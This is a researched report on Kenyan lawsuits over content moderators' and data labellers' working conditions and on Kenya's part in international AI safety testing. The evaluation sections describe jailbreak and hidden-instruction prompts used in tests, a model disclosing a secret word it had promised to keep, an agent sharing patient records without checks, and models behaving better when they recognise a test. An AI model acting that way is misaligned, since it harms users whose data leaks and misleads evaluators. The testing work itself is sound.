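Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid Sama $12.50 an hour and that the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70, that after-tax pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and managers. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a separate OpenAI job collecting images, some of them illegal in the United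 States.

In July 2023 four former workers on the project petitioned the National Assembly to investigate Sama and regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. They did not get the regulation they wanted. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that more than three years after the petition, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that supports technology workers, was still calling for tighter rules on outsourcing and investigations of the companies.

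### Motaung's suit and the mass dismissal

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged that misleading job advertisements had drawn disadvantaged recruits to Nairobi from across Africa, and that this amounted to forced labour and human trafficking. Sama replied that it had fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A month after he filed, the companies' lawyers asked for an order to stop him speaking to the press, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

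Meta asked the court to remove it from the case, arguing that its two companies, one American and one Irish, did no business in Kenya and were not subject to the Kenyan constitution. Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023. He agreed that Motaung had needed the court's permission to serve papers on Meta abroad but allowed him to apply for it, and Motaung obtained it in January 2024.

By then a larger case had begun. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and focus on labelling images for computer vision. Moderators said 260 people lost their jobs. Sama offered severance of 15 days' pay per year of service, an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of counselling. Meta moved the work to Majorel, another outsourcing firm. In March a group of moderators sued all three companies, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation for Motaung's suit and that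 Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.

Reports of how many people are suing range from 43 to 187. Forty-three people filed the petition, and on 13 April 2023 the labour court let another 133 join. The title of a ruling a week later lists 183. The appeal papers list 184 moderators, as the 4th to 187th respondents, after two Meta companies and Majorel. Press counts of 185 probably include Motaung. In 2026 the title of the joined case listed 187.

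### Who employed the moderators?

In April 2023, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi rejected Meta's objection to jurisdiction in the second case. He held that the case was a labour dispute and that it made no difference whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or virtual space within Kenya.

On 2 June Justice Byram Ongaya went much further, finding that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and Sama merely its agent. Meta owned the work, provided the software for it, set the rules, tracked the moderators' performance digitally and based their pay on the results. Sama recruited and trained people and supplied the office, so its role resembled a personnel department's. None of the companies had produced the outsourcing contract, which might have shown a different division of duties.

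Ongaya issued interim orders that would last until the trial. They barred the companies from ending the moderators' contracts, extended expiring contracts and required proper psychiatric care. They also barred Meta from giving the work to Majorel's new recruits unless the existing moderators kept their jobs. Foxglove (2023), the British non-profit that backed the moderators, celebrated the finding that the redundancy was unjustified.

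The moderators gained little from the orders. In August 2023 Meta agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of buying time. The moderators then asked the court to punish Meta for not paying their wages as ordered. Nderi declined in December because Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). He accepted that the companies had thought their conduct was lawful.

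Kenya's Court of Appeal gave two judgments on 20 September 2024, and much of the press covered only the one that favoured the workers. In that one, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), three judges dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction. Mutemi had argued that Meta does business in Kenya even without an office, because Facebook has millions of users there, earns money there and pays the country's digital service tax. The judges held that whether Meta operates in Kenya, and whether it employed the moderators, are questions of fact that need evidence, so they did not decide whether she was right. They also held that a court should throw out a claim before trial only if it is plainly hopeless.

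In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal used the same reasoning against the moderators. A judge considering an interim order should ask whether there is a serious case, whether money could repair the harm and, if in doubt, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Judge Ongaya had instead settled the disputed facts before anyone cross-examined a witness. The appeal judges set aside his whole ruling, including the finding that Meta was the employer.

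Ongaya's analysis of who controlled the work is still the most detailed by a Kenyan judge, and the trial court could reach the same conclusion after hearing the full evidence. But no Kenyan ruling currently in force names Meta as the moderators' employer.

### The April 2026 ruling

Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision, Capital FM reported in *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). The April ruling was procedural and did not find anyone liable or award any money. The labour court ordered witnesses for Meta, Sama and the occupational safety authorities to appear for cross-examination, and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

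It may still matter a good deal to the question of who employed the moderators. One witness, Meta director Laura O'Hanlon, had sworn that the company took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Ongaya had relied heavily on the view that the system did have them. Mutemi's team can now question O'Hanlon about what the software recorded and who at Meta saw it.

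### Facebook's ranking and the war in Tigray

Meareg v Meta, a case before the High Court, concerns Facebook's users. Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war between the federal government and Tigrayan forces, Facebook posts identified him by ethnicity and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. On 3 November a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022 with Katiba Institute and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who says similar posts have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

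The petitioners blame Facebook's ranking as well as its moderation. The ranking software predicts which posts a user will react to, comment on or share, and places those higher in the feed. Posts that frighten or enrage people tend to draw comments, so the software shows them to more people, who also comment. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) cites internal documents as evidence that Facebook preferred softer measures to removing hateful posts because removal would have lowered its engagement figures.

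It will be difficult to prove that ranking led to this particular death. The killers may have seen the posts because the software promoted them or because a friend passed them on, and Meta holds the data that could help show which happened. A claim that Meta should have removed the posts would need less technical evidence but would not challenge the ranking system.

Meta has so far argued that Kenyan courts should not hear the case because it is not registered in Kenya and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. The High Court rejected both arguments in April 2025. As Gathimba explains, the judge found jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) notes that the alleged harm extended to Kenya. The judge also considered the questions important enough for a bench of several judges.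 The hearing listed for 12 November 2026 concerned only whether the petitioners could add new evidence. As of the day before, no court had ruled on the ranking claim.

The petitioners want Meta to change its algorithm, hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages and set up a restitution fund for victims. Nothias puts the fund at $1.6 billion. An Associated Press story carried by Newsday says the moderators are claiming that same sum, and a caption in Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* puts their claim at 25.9 billion shillings. Both figures conflict with what Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal, that the moderators wanted one million shillings each, or about $1.4 million in total. The $1.6 billion claim was most likely made only in the Meareg case.

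### Unions, layoffs and a new suit

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed the African Content Moderators Union with help from Kenya's communications workers' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Data labellers set up the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 to seek better pay and mental-health support. Both groups face a problem similar to the one in the lawsuits. A union bargains with an employer, but the outsourcing firm that signs the contracts has little room to raise pay or slow the work if its client sets the price and the targets.

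Sama kept doing other work for Meta after it stopped moderating content. Meta ended that contract in 2026, and more than 1,100 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. The labour-rights group Equidem accuses Meta in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* of ending the contract to avoid accountability. Equidem may be right, but companies drop suppliers for many reasons, and the timing alone does not establish a motive. Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators filed a new suit against Meta and Sama in 2026, for 3.6 billion shillings. That is 120 million shillings each, 120 times the sum Majorel's lawyer described in the earlier case.

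### Jobs and liability

Sama had meanwhile raised its legal troubles with President Ruto, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, an investigation that The Elephant published in September (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). Technology workers say that Ruto promised in a speech on 9 December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The Senate passed a bill that would shield the clients of outsourcing firms from claims by the firms' workers. Thirty-five workers in content moderation, ride-hailing and other fields asked a court to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill, because the Senate had held no public hearings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

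The government's worry about jobs is reasonable. Clients can move moderation and labelling to another country within months, and Kenya has few other industries that hire as many young graduates. Litigation can also lead directly to job losses. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that Ongaya's orders had kept the firm from moderating content and that it had laid off more than 200 staff in December 2023.

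The workers answer that whoever controls the work should be liable for the harm it causes. If a client demands a decision every 60 seconds, its contractor cannot safely promise moderators more time. Their argument seems right for the pace of work, exposure to violent material and psychiatric care. It is less convincing for redundancy notices and shift rosters, which Sama managed itself. Parliament could make clients responsible for the first group of duties and contractors for the second, so that a client would know its costs before signing. The bill would relieve the client of both without obliging it to stay in Kenya, and the 1,100 layoffs show how quickly a client can leave.

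On 11 June 2026, however, the labour court ruled in favour of outsourced workers in a separate case, and Kenya's trade union federation said the judgment would help end discrimination between permanent staff and agency workers (Omelo and Nyarianya, 2026, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

Kenyans have little information to judge the bargain their government is offering. Atieno and her colleagues counted at least 12 publicly documented arrangements between the state and large technology companies since 2023, and found that the agreements behind many of them remain largely hidden. Outsiders can't check how many jobs the companies promised, or for how long, without seeing the texts.

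## Kenya in international AI safety diplomacy

Kenya's government has found it easier to join international AI agreements than to pass an AI law at home. Since November 2023 it has signed declarations on the most capable AI systems, joined a network of government bodies that test AI, and helped test how models behave in Kiswahili. The declarations are not legally binding, and the companies that build these systems are based outside Kenya.

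### What AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Its staff might send a model thousands of harmful requests and count how often it complies, or give it hacking tools and see how far it gets. Most institutes cannot block a product, but they give ministers evidence that does not come only from the developer. Britain launched the first one around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. A minister told the UK Parliament that its purpose was to build "public sector capability" in testing and research.

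Governments linked their institutes because people in dozens of countries use the same few models. Institutes that work alone repeat each other's tests or use methods too different to give comparable results. The United States also had a commercial reason. NIST, the American standards agency, said at the Network's launch that it hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

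### The Bletchley and Seoul texts

| Text | Date | Kenya included? | Other African states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Yes | Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | No | None |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on safety science | 21 May 2024 | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Yes | Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Mission statement of the Network | 21 November 2024 | Yes | None |

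The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China, as participants. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies and support an international research network.

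The agreement committed Kenya to very little. It let each country adapt its policies to its own circumstances and set no deadline, budget or reporting duty. The participants placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier AI, none of which is Kenyan. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, which was closer to Kenya's own interests.

The summit in Seoul six months later produced several documents with different signatories. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration, published by the UK government, in which they promised to develop networks between their safety institutes. They annexed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). No African state joined the declaration or the statement.

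The following day, Kenya was one of 27 countries that, with the EU, backed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples of dangerous abilities were helping non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They also recognised the need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and Kenya's technical work has been on such methods.

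At the Paris summit in February 2025, Kenya also signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

### Joining the Network

The science statement that Kenya had not signed became the founding document of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Germany and Italy had signed it and seemed likely to join. But in September 2024 the American secretaries of state and commerce announced that Kenya would fill the network's last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

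The members launched the Network in San Francisco that November. Their mission statement described them as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), so a country without an institute could belong.

KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that Philip Thigo represented Kenya at the launch. President Ruto had appointed him special envoy on technology in March 2024. His office sits between the presidency and the foreign ministry, and its role is diplomacy rather than laboratory work.

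The Network's test reports credit their Kiswahili chapters to "Kenya AISI", but there is little sign that such an institute exists. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., August 2025) stated that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Its co-author Stephanie Kasaon, listed under an organisation called AI Action Lab, is also one of four contributors with Kenyan roles in the test reports. The others are Angela Kinuthia, Jean Wangari and Michael Michie, the technology executive who sat on the national strategy's working group. "Kenya AISI" therefore looks like a small team assembled for the tests. It has no publicly known staff list or budget.

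In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. The membership did not change. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

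### Testing models in Kiswahili

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes measured this gap in its second joint exercise, led by Singapore. Members presented early results in Paris in the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues published the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

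The testers began with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated these prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages had only part of the set. Singapore's team ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download. A third model labelled each answer as acceptable if it was safe and relevant, and people fluent in the language checked the labels.

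On average, the annotators accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's, but Vij and her colleagues do not reveal which model was which. The models did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and their safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably, and in some categories the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points. For a Kenyan ministry adopting a chatbot, the choice of model could matter more than the language.

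The Kenyan annotators found that the models often mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Some answers gave part of an illegal method before mentioning that it was illegal. One model promised not to reveal a secret word and then disclosed it. The judge also made mistakes, such as failing to count as a refusal an answer that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" (Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't").

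The scores are a poor guide to current products because they come from single runs with few annotators, and both models date from 2024. The lesson about method is still relevant. In 2026 the Network's members agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

### Testing AI agents

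The third exercise covered agents, models that can use tools such as email or a payment system to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and built simulated tools for them. Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity.

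In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent opened contained a hidden malicious instruction. The remaining tasks were innocent requests that were vague or risky, such as emailing a document to someone who shares a name with another person. Human annotators read the agent's reasoning and every tool call before marking a pass or fail.

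| Kiswahili tasks | Number | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| Innocent request with a hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 79% | 32% |
| Innocent but vague or risky request | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

These scores are low, but Kiswahili was not the main reason. Model A averaged about 46 per cent across all the languages and Model B about 23 per cent, and the two together passed only around 40 per cent of the English tasks. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in the vague tasks, could not operate the tools. The figures for harmful requests are the most worrying, because the agent should have refused them. In one case Model A, the safer of the two, shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the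 patients had agreed.

The two models used as judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on almost 40 per cent of the Kiswahili tasks. A company that relied on such a judge to certify a Kiswahili agent would get many wrong answers, so testing still requires fluent human testers. Providing these testers is probably Kenya's most useful contribution to the Network, and it costs far less than building models.

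### Kenya at the United Nations and the African Union

Kenya has had a more visible role at the United Nations. It co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Thigo had joined the secretary-general's advisory body on AI in October 2023, as one of six Africans among its 39 members. He served as an individual expert and joined months before he became envoy, so the seat was not strictly Kenya's.

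Kenya's clearest success came in December 2025, when the UN Environment Assembly, meeting in Nairobi, adopted a resolution Kenya had proposed on the environmental sustainability of AI. The UN Environment Programme must now report on AI's benefits and risks for the environment, including its use of energy, water and minerals and the electronic waste it creates. The resolution sets no limits on data centres.

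Segun and colleagues note that Kenya also hosted the African consultation of a diplomatic process on responsible military use of AI in 2024. In a January newsletter on the envoy's work, the Italian Embassy in Nairobi (2026) describes a session for defence and security institutions, with an emphasis on human control and international humanitarian law.

Kenya has mostly aligned with common positions at the African Union. Its national strategy is consistent with the AU's continental strategy, and CIPIT notes that both stress local skills, datasets and computing power. Segun and colleagues want the AU to go further, with an African AI safety institute, safety tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual forum. Countries that cannot each afford their own institute could share the cost of testing through an African one.

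### What Kenya wants and whether one seat is enough

Kenyan officials largely discuss AI safety as a development issue. At the Network's launch, Thigo spoke of making the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", the Kenya News Agency reported. He has since said Kenya is moving "from being merely a user to a creator of technology", according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. At a Nairobi forum with Italian partners, he called for a partnership "beyond traditional aid", according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). In practice, that means computing power, models that work in African languages and a say in the rules.

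Segun and colleagues argue that Africans still have limited influence over the safety agenda. They worry that powerful states' focus on technical dangers will crowd out social and economic harms, to which African countries are more exposed. The Network's history gives their argument some support, since the United States announced Kenya's place and the members built on a statement that no African government had signed. The Network's tests cover what models do but not the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content for AI and social-media companies, which are the AI harm Kenyan courts have dealt with most.

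Opoku replies that Kenya has used its seats to shape decisions, and cites the environment resolution. He is an advocate, since he runs an index of African AI governance and presents Kenya as its model, but he is right about the resolution. There is less evidence that Kenya has shaped decisions inside the Network. Its ten fraud tasks added a risk familiar in a country where most adults use mobile money, and the Kiswahili results depended on its annotators, but neither contribution amounts to setting the agenda. The Network's tests would also have to include more than one African language or country to be representative of Africa.

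### Local groups and the 2026 safety report

Few people in Nairobi work on AI safety full-time. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan researcher and another co-author of the African agenda paper, founded the ILINA Program, which trains Africans to research the risks of advanced AI. PauseAI Kenya belongs to an international campaign to halt training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. The texts Kenya signed at Bletchley and Seoul do not call for such a halt, and the group has no documented influence on government policy.

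In September 2026 officials and academics met at Daystar University to discuss the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for governments. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that the speakers heard that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for all testing bodies. The Network's testers had also seen signs of this when a few agents carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing the same in the real world. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a good score in Kiswahili or any other language is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

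Much of the discussion at Daystar, however, was about Kenya's own policy. Emmanuel Kata of the government's ICT security directorate said officials were still validating the draft. Laban Ayiro, the university's vice chancellor, wanted AI research to include private universities and the consultation to include informed people. He warned that a hall full of people who know nothing about AI would produce "obvious answers".
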